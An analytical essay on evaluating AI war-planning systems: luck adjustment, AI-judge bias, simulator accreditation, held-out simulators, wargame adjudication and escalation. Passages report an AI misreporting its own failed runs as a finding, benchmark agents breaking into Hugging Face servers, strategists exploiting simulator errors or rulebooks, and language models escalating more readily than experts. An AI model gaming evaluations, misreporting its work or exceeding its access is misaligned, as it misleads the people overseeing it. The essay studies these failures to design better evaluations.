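Poker researchers judge by the result but try to remove the luck from it, because even long matches can be inconclusive. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. They won by a margin that professionals consider huge, but it was only on the edge of statistical significance.

Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *AIVAT*, introduced a method that gets more out of each hand. For a chance event, such as the deal of a card, it works like this:

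1. List the possible outcomes with their odds, which the deck fixes.
2. Estimate what the player's position would be worth after each outcome, and average these values using the odds.
3. Subtract the estimated value after the card that actually came. The difference is positive if the player was unlucky and negative if the player was lucky.
4. Add the differences for all such events to the chips the player really won or lost.

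In symbols,

adjusted result = actual result + Σ (average estimated value before the event − estimated value after it)

Suppose a player has a one-in-four chance of a card that would make the position worth 60 chips, and any other card would make it worth −20. The average is 0.25 × 60 − 0.75 × 20 = 0. If the good card comes and the player wins 50 chips, the correction is 0 − 60 = −60, and the adjusted result is 50 − 60 = −10, because the player won 10 chips less than the position was worth after the good card.

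Poor estimates of value remove less luck, but they don't bias the score, provided that the odds are right. If the good card were really worth only 30 chips, the evaluator would still subtract 60 a quarter of the time and add 20 the rest of the time, and these corrections average zero. Burch and colleagues prove this in general, so players cannot raise their scores by tailoring their play to the method.

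AIVAT corrects for luck in a poker program's own choices as well as in the cards. Good players randomise, for example by bluffing only some of the time, and evaluators who know the program's probabilities can treat its choices as chance events. They can also average over the other private cards the program might have held, because the opponent could not see its cards and would have acted the same way.

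In a million hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the full AIVAT method reduced the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, from 26.0 chips a hand to 8.1. The number of hands needed for a given precision is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. Estimating a player's average winnings to within 0.05 chips a hand with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 26 / 0.05)², or about 1.04 million hands, without AIVAT and about 101,000 with it.

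Needing a ninth as many campaigns would matter a great deal in war. When the evaluator measured margins of victory, it took 498 campaigns to distinguish a strategist that wins 55% of them from one that wins half. If the spread were a third as large, it would take about 55.

The method is exact only if evaluators know the odds of chance events, and in war they have to estimate them. Suppose they score an army's position out of 100, giving it 70 if a port stays open and 20 if a storm closes it. They believe such a storm comes one time in ten, so the expected score is 65. To correct for luck, they add 45 points when the storm comes and subtract 5 when it doesn't. If storms really come three times in ten, the AI strategist gets an average of 0.3 × 45 − 0.7 × 5 = 10 undeserved points per campaign, and a longer record will not remove this bias. The bias equals the error in the estimated probability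 (0.2) times the difference between the two scores (50).

Evaluators can get fair odds for storms from weather records and for missile failures from test firings, but nobody has odds for a Tsar's refusal to make peace. They could correct only for events with known odds and leave the rest of the luck in the result. This would be honest but less powerful. In the same poker test, correcting for the cards alone reduced the spread by 18%, which means about a third fewer hands are needed for the same precision. Evaluators should also write down the odds before the campaign, because afterwards a vendor will be tempted to describe every setback as a freak accident.

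In a simulation, or in a wargame that settles combat with dice, the odds are part of the rules, so the correction for luck can be exact. Where rulings depend on a referee's judgment, the correction would not remove the luck of which referee was on duty.

### Raters who cannot follow the plan

Luck adjustment works fairly well even when evaluators can't follow a strategist's plans. If an AI strategist gives up a port for reasons nobody understands, evaluators may undervalue its position, but as long as they have the right odds for chance events, this mistake only makes their estimate less precise and doesn't bias it.

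Experts rating an AI strategist's plans may mark one down because they can't see why it works. The better the strategist is relative to its raters, the more often this could happen. Clausewitz warned critics not to use the limits of their own minds as the standard, and thought they could recognise a great general's genius only through results.

They may also make the opposite mistake and reward a plan for being well written. Weist and Kepley mention the concern that officers will assume polished text in correct doctrinal language is superior, and that the text's coherence can hide conflicts between priorities that a human staff would have argued about.

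AI raters would solve the problem of volume, and they might follow plans that people can't. But they tend to favour AI work. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that AI judges strongly favoured AI-written stories even when all information about who wrote them was removed, a preference human judges did not share. Using a rival company's model as the judge may not help. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a study of feedback to students, attributes the bias to AI judges favouring text that resembles what they would write, whoever wrote it.

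Style seems to cause much of the models' preference for their own work. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a shared list, so there was no prose to recognise. The preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made the selection, and returned when the experimenters attached labels, even false ones. A military evaluator could copy this by having clerks rewrite every plan as a standard table of forces, places and times, without the author's name. This should help with human raters too, although an unusual plan might still reveal its author.

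Checking whether the remedy had worked would be difficult, because a judge that gives AI plans higher marks may be biased, or the plans may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two explanations by comparing the judge's scores with trusted "gold" judgments of quality, but the evaluator has no such judgments for an opaque war plan.

### What evaluators can still score

Staff can check whether a plan is feasible without understanding why it should win, and software can do this for thousands of options. A rule against infrared weapons under cloud would have caught Claude's example. Staff can also check that the plan follows its orders, which means that it pursues the stated aim, uses only the assigned forces and stays within limits such as a ban on striking the enemy's homeland.

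Evaluators should not average these checks into one mark. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that the leading models met 65% of the requirements for work at the research group Epoch AI, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one task, a model gave the systems it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs returned nothing, and it then reported these failures as a key finding. A plan with an error that serious would fail no matter how many other checks it passed.

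Evaluators can also score intermediate results that the AI strategist predicts in advance, such as the port opening by day 5 or the enemy's reserves moving north by day 12. Clausewitz thought a decision was easy to judge when cause and effect were close together, and harder to judge as the chain between them grew. Ten intermediate results in a campaign provide more evidence than one final result, but not ten times as much, because a failure on day 5 makes a failure on day 12 more likely. If the correlation between each pair of results is 0.3, the earlier formula gives an effective sample size of 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7. Evaluators can learn more from these predictions by also scoring the probabilities the system attaches to them.

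A plan can reach every intermediate goal and still be bad. In 1797 Napoleon drove the Austrians back through the Alps, as he had intended, and his advance looked well judged from his own headquarters. Clausewitz pointed out that the government in Paris could see that the French armies on the Rhine could not move for another six weeks. Had Austria used that time to shift troops from the Rhine against Napoleon, it could have destroyed his army and won the whole campaign.

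## Checking the simulation before trusting its results

Simulators can supply the thousands of campaigns that history cannot. Evaluators could run an AI strategist's plan overnight under ten thousand combinations of weather, luck and enemy orders, and calculate how often it succeeds. But that success rate is useful to a commander only as far as the simulation resembles a real war. The US military has a formal procedure for deciding when the resemblance is close enough.

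### Who checks what, and who signs

The Department of Defense's current rules are in *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024), which replaced a 2009 instruction. Besides validation and accreditation, it requires *verification*, which means checking the software against its developer's description of what it should do.

Suppose the developer's specification has truck convoys moving at 40 kilometres an hour. Verification checks whether the simulated trucks move at that speed, and validation checks whether real trucks do, at night, on those roads, with drones overhead. If real trucks manage only 35, an official who wants to know whether fuel will arrive within a week might still accredit the simulator, but one who is timing an attack to the hour should refuse. Each accreditation covers only one stated use because how much an error matters depends on the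 use.

The service or agency that develops a simulation must verify and validate it, and the one that uses it must accredit it. Each service has the final say on whether widely shared simulations represent its own forces accurately, and the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final say for foreign forces. If the US Navy were defending the island in the earlier example, it would approve the model of its own ships, and the Defense Intelligence Agency would approve the model of the landing fleet. The instruction gives nobody a similar final say on whether the simulation accurately represents what happens when the two fleets meet, although an AI strategist's plan depends mostly on that.

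The Department of Defense's *Documentation of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation (VV&A) for Models and Simulations* (2008), a separate standard also known as MIL-STD-3022, provides templates for a verification and validation plan and report, and for an accreditation plan and report. It was last changed in 2012 and is still in force. Together, the four documents record the software version, the sources and dates of its data, its known limitations, its intended use, and who made the accreditation decision. The accrediting authority therefore approves one version, with particular data, for one use.

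The statement of intended use has to cover the class of problem, the kind of output, and how people will use the simulation, for instance with officers making the decisions or in large numbers of random runs. A simulator that a command has accredited for staff training would need a new accreditation before an AI strategist could use it to search for plans.

Stricter rules apply when the military uses simulation in place of live tests of the equipment it buys. These rules would probably cover an AI strategist if the Pentagon tested it as it tests other systems. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids validating a simulation with data used to create, fit or train it. When live data are missing, testers can use more detailed models or expert review, but the lack of data may also prevent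 accreditation.

Checks on combat simulations often rely mainly on expert judgement. A reader commenting on Lawrence's *Do Training Models Need Validation?* (2019) wrote that experts had judged whether the behaviour in the Army's training simulations looked right, without comparing the results with historical battles. This is only one comment, but the RAND statistician James Hodges described much the same practice in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (1991). He wrote that validating a combat model usually meant checking whether its output was reasonable and changing the model if it wasn't. A simulator tuned this way reproduces what its experts already believe, so it may give a low score to an unfamiliar plan, just as expert raters do.

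### Fitting battles that have already happened

Trevor Dupuy, an American military historian, argued for a tougher standard in a 1990 talk, reprinted as the Dupuy Institute's *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (2017). He said a combat model is valid only if, for a number of past battles, it consistently reproduces who won, how fast each side lost men, and how fast the attacker advanced.

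The best-known attempt to match a model to a battle uses equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War. In 1954, J. H. Engel applied them to the American capture of Iwo Jima from Japan in 1945. If *A* is the number of American troops on the island, *J* the number of Japanese, and *r*(*t*) the number of Americans landing each day, then

d*A*/d*t* = *r*(*t*) − *βJ*

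d*J*/d*t* = −*αA*

In the model, each Japanese soldier puts *β* Americans out of action per day, and each American puts *α* Japanese out of action. Engel had daily records of American losses, but for the Japanese he knew only that their starting strength was 21,500 and that practically none were left at the end. He chose *α* = 0.0106 so that Japanese strength would run out when the battle ended, after 36 days, and *β* = 0.0544 so that American losses would match the actual total of about 20,000. The calculated daily figures for American strength then closely matched the real ones.

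This test was weaker than it sounds because Engel's method guaranteed that the totals would match, leaving only the shape of one curve between its two ends to check. A planner before the landing would have had to guess *α* and *β*, the effectiveness of each American and Japanese soldier, and the result is sensitive to both. In the equations, the Americans win without reinforcements if *αA*² is greater than *βJ*², where *A* and *J* are the initial numbers of American and Japanese troops. With Engel's values, the 54,000 troops of the first landing would have won without reinforcements, but they would have lost if each Japanese soldier had been a quarter more effective.

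Researchers later got daily figures for both sides in two much larger battles, the Ardennes in 1944–45 and Kursk in 1943. According to the Dupuy Institute, the databases were designed for validating combat models, and some of their categories matched those of an unfinished US Army campaign model. In 2004, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes used the data to compare several forms of Lanchester's equations. None fit particularly well. Several fit about equally badly because different coefficients could make up for the differences between the equations.

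A planner would draw opposite conclusions from these equations about whether to commit the reserves. In Engel's version, doubling your force doubles the enemy's daily losses. In another, the logarithmic law, each side's losses depend only on its own size, so doubling your force doubles your own losses and leaves the enemy's unchanged. If both equations describe past battles about equally well, an AI strategist has little historical reason to prefer the one that favors committing the reserves.

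More elaborate models can have the same weakness. The Dupuy Institute tested one called the TNDM and concluded that it could predict the winner of a modern battalion-level battle over 90% of the time. In seven of the modern battles, though, the analysts got the right winner by multiplying the strength of the better-trained force, usually by about two. They might have known beforehand which side was better trained, but they chose the multiplier knowing who had won, and a planner would need it before the fighting.

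### Forecasts of the 1991 Gulf War

In December 1990, Joshua Epstein of the Brookings Institution used his own combat model to estimate that the United States would suffer roughly 3,000 to 16,000 casualties if it led a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. In the war that followed, it suffered about 150 battle deaths and 467 wounded. The low end of the forecast was about five times the actual total, and the high end was more than 25 times the total.

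Epstein had developed the model to assess a war in Europe between NATO and the Soviet bloc. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, quotes a warning from a 1988 congressional publication that the model "cannot be used to predict the outcome of a real conflict" because no equation could include leadership or morale. The political scientist John Mearsheimer came closer in a newspaper article just before the bombing began, when he forecast a decisive American victory with losses below 1,000. This case shows how wrong a serious model can be about a war only weeks away. One war isn't enough to show that informed judgment beats modelling, since with many people forecasting, somebody was likely to come close.

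### The base of sand

Paul Davis of RAND and Donald Blumenthal, a consultant to the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, thought such failures had deeper causes. Both had built and used military models. In *The Base of Sand Problem* (1991), they argued that the Pentagon was paying for faster computers and better networks while spending little to find out whether its combat models were true.

Davis and Blumenthal reported that military organisations accepted new models for reasons that had little to do with evidence, for example because a model gave the same answers as the old one but faster, or because it agreed with the most senior officer concerned. In 1989, analysts' estimates of the minimum number of divisions NATO needed to hold its front ranged from 15 to 45. In November 1990, with an offensive against Iraq under discussion, most of the models analysts were using dealt almost entirely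 with American forces on the defensive.

Inaccurate models also taught officers false lessons. Some large wargames divided the map into hexagons and gave each one the average terrain of its area, so players came to believe that certain regions were impassable when they weren't. Players also learned that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers, because the models underestimated the effect of surprise, speed and flanking moves.

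Simulators have improved in the 35 years since the paper appeared in 1991, but its main complaint was a lack of evidence, which more computing power doesn't supply. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) traces that complaint to a 1975 RAND study that recommended moving talent from building models to empirical research, including field tests.

Davis and Blumenthal also explained that bad models had done less harm than one might expect because the small teams that used them knew their weaknesses and worked around them. They warned that serious errors would become much more likely once people used models without knowing much about what was in them. An AI strategist searching a simulator could almost entirely remove the safeguard those teams provided, since nobody would review most of the runs.

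They preferred to let the office sponsoring each study decide whether to approve a model, because they expected a central approval office to lead to "bureaucratic mischief". Simulators are now accredited for a specific use, which is closer to their view than general approval would be, but this system relies on the sponsor to admit when a simulator isn't good enough.

### What makes a model testable at all

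Hodges and his RAND colleague James Dewar addressed a more basic problem in *Is It You or Your Model Talking?* (1992). They argued that nobody can validate a model's predictions unless the situation it represents meets four conditions:

1. People can observe and measure it.
2. Its structure stays constant over time.
3. It also stays constant when conditions that the model leaves out vary.
4. It provides ample data for testing predictions.

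Planetary orbits meet all four conditions. A campaign only partly meets the first, because observers can count ships and sometimes casualties but can't measure an army's will to fight. Even at Iwo Jima, Engel had no daily count of Japanese troops. Campaigns fail the second condition when new weapons or tactics change how armies fight. They fail the third because leaders, alliances and domestic politics affect the result, and few models include them. They fail the fourth because wars are rare, and armies fought most past wars with weapons no longer in use.

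Some parts of a campaign model are much easier to check. Evaluators can measure how fast a ship sails, how much fuel a tank burns and how often a missile hits a target on a test range. Three defenders of military modelling wrote in 2018 that developers validate the physics of their models with data from approved sources. The Dupuy Institute replied in *Physics-based Aspects of Combat* (2019) that this limits validation to models without people in them. Both points are right, so a sensible accreditation would treat physics and human behaviour separately. It could certify a campaign simulator for estimating whether the fuel will last but not for predicting whether the enemy will surrender.

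Hodges thought that an unvalidated model could still be useful for purposes that don't require true predictions. It can organise data, drive an automatic system that people judge by its real results, support certain one-sided arguments, suggest ideas, help sell an idea by illustrating it, or train people to behave in a certain way.

A simulator that makes war easier than it really is would still be valuable for screening out bad AI plans. Hodges's example was JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons always worked as advertised. Real combat would be harder on a new weapon, so failure in JANUS was a good reason to reject it, but success was not enough to justify buying it. Similarly, if radios never fail in a simulator and trucks never break down, a plan that runs out of fuel there will almost certainly run out in a war. This reasoning works only where the simulator is easier than reality.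 It would be a mistake to reject a plan built on surprise because it failed in a simulator that leaves out the advantages of surprise.

Hodges joked that researchers looking for ideas could skip the combat model, have his 15-year-old nephew write numbers in the blanks on their charts, and keep the charts for which they could think of a plausible explanation. His serious point was that, logically, they would be no worse off than with a model's numbers, because either method would give them only a suggestion, and they would have to look elsewhere for evidence that it was true.

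### Sampling error and simulator error

Suppose an AI strategist's plan succeeds in 6,000 of 10,000 simulated campaigns. The margin of error from luck in the runs, at 95% confidence, is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000) ≈ 0.01, or about 1 percentage point

A briefing could report a success rate of 60%, plus or minus 1 point, as long as everyone understood that this was the rate in the simulator. Suppose the differences between the simulator's success rates and the real ones have a standard deviation of 15 points, with errors in either direction equally likely. The sampling error has a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points, so the combined standard deviation is √(15² + 0.5²), or about 15 points. The 95% range for the real success rate is then 60 ± 29, or about 31% to 89%.

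After 100 runs, the range would have been 29% to 91%. The other 9,900 runs narrowed it by less than two points at each end, and a billion more would barely change it. The Pentagon's testing manual also distinguishes random error, which shrinks as testers add samples, from systematic error, which doesn't.

The 15-point figure is an assumption. Measuring it would take many real campaigns, because each one shows only whether a plan worked, not whether its chance of working was 45% or 75%. An evaluator who can't justify a single figure should try several. A vendor who reports only the sampling error in effect assumes that the simulator is perfect.

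Comparing two plans in one simulator is safer than predicting how either will do, because errors that affect both cancel out. If each plan's score has a standard error of 15 points, and the plans are similar enough that their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(2 × 0.1), or about 7 points. If the AI's plan then leads by 10 points, and the evaluator had no earlier reason to favour either plan, there is about a 93% chance that the AI's plan is better. If the AI's plan is so unusual that the correlation is only 0.3, the standard error rises to about 18 points and the chance falls to 71%. Simulators therefore compare an AI strategist with a human staff most reliably when their plans are similar, although the comparison matters least in that case.

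### Planners that find the simulator's mistakes

Simulator error matters more if an AI strategist also uses the simulator to choose its plan. Suppose it generates 1,000 plans that would all do equally well in a real war, and picks the one with the highest simulated score. Suppose also that the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of the 1,000 scores will on average be 3.24 standard deviations too high, so the chosen plan will look about 16 points better than it is (3.24 × 5). The exaggeration would be about 8 points with ten plans and about 24 with a million.

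Searching is still worthwhile if the plans differ in quality. If their real success rates also vary by 5 points, the winner of 1,000 will look about 23 points better than the average plan but will really be about 11 points better. An evaluator who knew both spreads could halve the apparent advantage to get a fair estimate.

That correction fails if the simulator scores some plans less accurately than others. Suppose 990 of the plans are conventional, and the simulator's error for them is only 2 points because its builders checked it against plans of that kind. The other ten rely on untried moves, and its error for them is 15 points. Even if all 1,000 plans are equally good, one of the untried ten will get the top score about 98% of the time. The search therefore tends to pick the plans that the simulator scores least accurately, and officers often can't check these plans either.

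A program can find such plans without any intention to cheat. In 1981 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat entered a tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction wargame, with a fleet that his program EURISKO had helped to design by working through the rules. Human players thought the swarm of slow, heavily armoured ships looked ridiculous, but it won. The win was legitimate because the game consisted only of its rules, whereas a war simulator's rules are somebody's estimate of how real wars work. An AI strategist that searched for plans in one of the models with averaged terrain might leave a flank undefended because the model treated the ground beside it as impassable, when a real enemy could drive across it.

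Human players in a training game rarely do this much damage, because they play only a few games, mostly as they would really fight, and an umpire can overrule an absurd result. Trainers sometimes make a simulator less realistic on purpose. Hodges described a train-driving simulator that showed black-and-white stripes in the side windows, because realistic telegraph poles appeared to flicker and distracted the trainees. The stripes helped people learn to drive, but an automatic planner would treat them as part of the railway. So an authority could reasonably accredit a simulator for training a staff and still refuse to let an AI strategist optimise against it.

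### Simulators the planner has never seen

Hodges also warned against testing an automatic system on the model that drives it. That model satisfies every assumption the system makes, so it is the easiest possible test. The simplest remedy is to keep a second simulator hidden from the AI strategist. The strategist uses the first simulator to search for a plan and submits only one, which evaluators then run in the second.

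The 16 points of false advantage disappear on average if the two simulators' errors are unrelated, but about 8 points remain if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The second simulator and its scores also have to stay hidden from the vendor. A vendor who sees the scores can revise and resubmit plans until one does well, which is a slower way of searching for plans that benefit from the simulator's errors.

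Averaging several simulators also reduces the error in a predicted success rate, but less so when their errors are correlated. If three simulators each err by 15 points and their errors are unrelated, the error of their average is about 9 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the three are only as useful as 1.5 independent simulators, and the error is about 12 points. Real simulators could easily be that similar. If the Defense Intelligence Agency approves the enemy forces in all of them, any mistake it makes about the enemy's missiles will probably appear in each. The naval tactician Wayne Hughes, whom Gallitelli cites, found that militaries consistently overestimate weapons before using them in war. Adding simulators doesn't remove an error that every builder makes in the same direction.

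Varying the assumptions inside one simulator helps to show what a plan depends on. Evaluators can halve the missiles' accuracy, delay the supply ships by a week or make the enemy's troops braver, and see whether the plan still beats the staff's. *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (Bigelow and Davis, 2003) addresses cases where planners have to use models whose validity is highly uncertain. A plan that does fairly well under most assumptions is a better choice than one that does brilliantly under a single set. But evaluators can vary only what the simulator includes. They also have to watch for sudden jumps in the results. Hodges cited RAND research on simple combat models in which a side withdrew once the odds got bad enough. Tiny changes to the inputs of those models produced wildly different results.

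*IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), from Zhengzhou University in China, describes a system that writes plans and checks them automatically. A team of language-model agents turns a commander's intent into orders for several platforms. The system then runs each plan in a combat simulator against an opponent that predicts where the most important units will go and moves to stop them. The system's plans raised mission success by 19.4% and cut operational cost by 41.7% compared with plans that a language model wrote in one step. The opponent also suppressed plans 31.8% more effectively than a rule-based one did.

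The adaptive opponent is an improvement on a scripted one. But the comparison was with another AI method, not a human staff, and all three results come from one simulator, ACTS. Huang and colleagues describe their checking as high-fidelity because ACTS models movement, weapon ranges, random hits and damage in detail. Davis and Blumenthal had cautioned that detail multiplies uncertain inputs without necessarily making a model more accurate. A smarter opponent can expose a plan's tactical weaknesses, but it still fights by the rules of ACTS, including any errors about range or damage. Running the same plans in a simulator built by another team, with its own weapons data, would show how much of the 19.4% depends on ACTS.

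## What wargames against people and machines show

A wargame tests a plan against an opponent who can work out its purpose, and a plan that beats ten thousand simulated enemies can still fail that test. If an AI strategist's plan depends on the enemy leaving a port unguarded, the opposing player can see the danger and guard the port.

An AI strategist's opponent in a wargame can be a person or another machine. Human opponents are slow and expensive, but a real war would be fought against people. Machines can play millions of games, and in several games with hidden information they now play better than the best humans.

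### Superhuman play with hidden information

Stratego is a board wargame in which each player has 40 pieces of different ranks. Players can see where the enemy's pieces are but can't identify a piece until it fights. Expensive earlier attempts to build a Stratego AI fell short of the top humans. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a system that passed that level by a wide margin for a few thousand dollars. It trained on 163 million games against itself, according to InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026). One of its neural networks estimates what the enemy's hidden pieces are from how they have moved. Ataraxos then plays out candidate moves against several plausible arrangements of those pieces and uses the results to choose a move.

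Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four in a 20-game Stratego series against Pim Niemeijer, whose four world championships tie the record. According to the developers' archive, AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, he knew that Ataraxos would play a fixed strategy throughout, so he could look for weaknesses and exploit them in later games. Counting only the 16 games that had a winner, the 95% lower bound on Ataraxos's win rate is about 74%.

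In Fog of War chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm's *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2026) reports that their AI, Obscuro, was significantly stronger in tests than the previous best program and human players, including the world's best.

Generals.io, an online game, is closer to a military campaign. Two players start from hidden bases on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares and move every half second. Territory and captured castles produce soldiers, so a player must decide when to expand, when to mass an army and when to strike. Players see only their own squares and the ones next to them, so they can feint or march an army unseen around the enemy's flank. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an AI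 for seven days on four graphics processors. During training it played only against itself, and its only feedback was whether it had won. Over two months on the game's public ladder, it won 82.5% of 1,147 rated games.

The AI also beat the two strongest humans, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18. The shorter record is much weaker evidence than it looks. Although it covers 50 consecutive games under identical rules, it barely rules out an even match, because the lower bound on the AI's win rate is only 51%, compared with 68% for the longer record.

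Straka and colleagues searched the network for components that matched human ideas of what matters in the game, but most had no clear meaning. One did seem to track the likely position of the enemy base. On turns after the armies had met but before the player had seen the base, it focused on or next to the correct three-by-three block of squares 79% of the time, compared with 12% for a random guess. The network is therefore an opaque strategist with a convincing record, though only in one online game.

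### What the board leaves out

In *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*, Zewe (2026) suggests that the system could someday help people make strategic decisions when some information is hidden. It might, but it would need a new track record for those decisions, because these games have three things that wars don't.

The game Generals.io has a complete set of rules. For example, when two armies meet, each soldier cancels out one enemy soldier. Straka and colleagues wrote their own copy of the game to train an AI and checked it by replaying 10,000 ranked games. The copy matched the real board on every square at every turn, so the AI learned in a simulator with practically no error. Military modellers, by contrast, have trouble reproducing even one past battle.

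Players also know their aim. In Generals.io, it is always to capture the enemy's base. In the Korean War, the American-led forces set out to restore South Korea, decided after an early success to take the North as well, and eventually settled for roughly the old border. Even a perfect plan for any one of these aims would have been the wrong plan for part of the war.

The last is an undisputed score. Each game of Generals.io ends in a win or a loss, and a public scoreboard shows the exact size of both armies throughout. Commanders in a real war don't get an accurate daily count of the enemy's soldiers.

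The results remove one objection to AI strategists, that machines can't cope with bluffing and hidden information. They provide less evidence about how safe the play is, since superhuman AI players of other games have had flaws that much weaker opponents could exploit.

### The Mindgame tournament

The US Marine Corps is running a contest that is closer to real war. Harper (2026), in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament*, reports that it was due to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027. Service members, government civilians and defence contractors could apply. Players compete online against an AI from the company Strategy Robot. They use Command Professional Edition, a detailed simulation of modern warfare, in scenarios that include drone swarms and carrier strike groups. The Marine Corps says that the AI anticipates its opponents' actions and adjusts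 its strategy during the game, rather than following a script.

If the AI wins most of its games, the Marine Corps will know that the AI can beat motivated volunteers at fighting with these forces under Command's rules. That would be good evidence that it can serve the tournament's stated purpose of giving people a highly trained adversary to practise against.

A win over the volunteers in Command would be weaker evidence for letting the AI plan a campaign. The volunteers are not a headquarters staff working with its usual time and intelligence reports, and some may be learning the software as they play. If the game doesn't pause for them, the AI could also win by handling more ships and drones at once than a person can, which is useful in a battle but has little to do with strategy. A win also wouldn't show that real missiles and crews behave as they do in Command.

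The organisers could make the results more useful by having people play each other in the same scenarios. Both players in Generals.io start on roughly equal terms, so a 50% win rate is the natural benchmark, but a carrier group and a swarm of drones are not evenly matched. If people defending the carrier beat people attacking it 70% of the time, an AI that wins 70% of its games as the defender has done no better than a person would.

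### Who decides what happened

Stratego's rules settle every fight, but a wargame about a real campaign usually needs a referee, or adjudicator, to decide what each move achieves. Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in wargaming, argues that this power makes the adjudicator the dominant player rather than a neutral controller. Epstein (2026) took up that argument in *Thumb on the scale* and measured how much an adjudicator's rulings vary when everything else stays the same.

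The US Naval War College distinguishes three methods of adjudicating wargames. Under *rigid* adjudication, fixed rules and data settle each move. Under *semi-rigid* adjudication, the rules produce a result, which the lead adjudicator may change. Under *free* adjudication, the adjudicators decide from professional judgement. The Kriegsspiel of the 1820s used tables and dice, but by the 1870s many umpires had switched to judgement because the rules were too slow.

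Epstein used records of nine games with 378 player actions in total. The games dealt with the aftermath of a break-in rather than a battle. In July 2026, AI agents working on an OpenAI benchmark broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A script supplied the players' moves, and each action came with a claimed probability of success and a list of points for and against it. The adjudicator turned these into a target for a 20-sided die roll, which decided whether the action worked.

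In one case a player claimed a 60% chance of success and the die showed 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2 for the strength of the arguments, so the action succeeded. An AI referee working under free rules set the target at 12 and added nothing, so the same roll failed.

Two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each refereed all the actions twice, with the same die rolls both times. Under semi-rigid rules, the repeat changed 2.9% of outcomes for Claude and 6.1% for Gemini. Under free rules, it changed 15.9% and 13.5%. Replacing one model with the other changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than repeating the same model did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

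These rates matter because a few rulings can decide a campaign. Suppose a game depends on three rulings, each with a 15% chance of changing if the referee rules again. The chance that at least one changes is 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. If each has a 4.5% chance of changing, the chance falls to 13%.

Epstein also tried a panel of four AI referees, which reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes. The reversals went both ways, so the number of successful actions rose only from 271 to 279, and an evaluator checking whether the panel was too generous would have seen almost nothing wrong. Looking for doubt among the referees wouldn't have helped either, because they never used the option to answer "not sure" and disagreed about as much on the reversed rulings as on the others.

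Conclusions based on few rulings were the most fragile. Of the four findings originally published from the exercise, one depended on 15 rulings, and its count changed whenever a referee repeated the work. Another depended on 190 rulings and barely changed.

Epstein's experiment can't show which rulings were right, because the exercise had no correct answers and no human referees ruled on the same actions. People might be more or less consistent than the AI models. Unlike in a live game, the players also couldn't react to a ruling.

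Rigid rules avoid the inconsistency, but a clever player can exploit them. In this exercise, the rulebook set the target from the player's claimed odds, so an AI strategist that learned this could claim a 95% chance for every action and succeed nearly every time. A free referee would probably notice the trick, but might be swayed by a well-written argument. Semi-rigid rules look like the best compromise for testing an AI strategist. The tables would ignore the player's claims, and the referee would write down the reason for each departure from the tables.

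### When the sponsor changes the game

A sponsor can alter a result far more than a referee can. In 2002, the US military held Millennium Challenge, a huge exercise that combined simulation with live forces to test new ideas about fighting. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy side. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the Americans could not intercept them, then struck first with missiles and small boats. The simulated attack sank more than a dozen American warships, including an aircraft carrier.

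The organisers refloated the fleet and carried on. They also restricted what the enemy could do, for example by making it reveal air defences it wanted to hide. Van Riper gave up command of the enemy side in protest, and the American side won.

Restarting the exercise was reasonable, because thousands of troops were waiting to practise their part and would have learned little by going home. But the second game was played under different conditions. Its result was no evidence that the new ideas would work against a free opponent, and the best evidence on that question was the defeat in the first game.

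Restarts can distort a long record too. If a sponsor replays every loss once and counts the replay instead, a strategist that wins half its games will appear to win 75% of them.

### Winning and escalating

An AI strategist could also build a good record of wins by escalating, so evaluators should separately measure how far and how soon it escalates in a crisis, and whether it ever backs down.

*Human vs. Machine*, a 2024 study by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, was an early comparison of language models with people. In it, 107 national-security experts, in 21 teams, played through a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 simulated teams of players in the same scenario. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the game's 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on eight. In the first of the game's two moves, the models escalated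 more readily than the experts. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to what they did. Both models are long out of date, but the study had a human baseline, which the newer experiments below lack.

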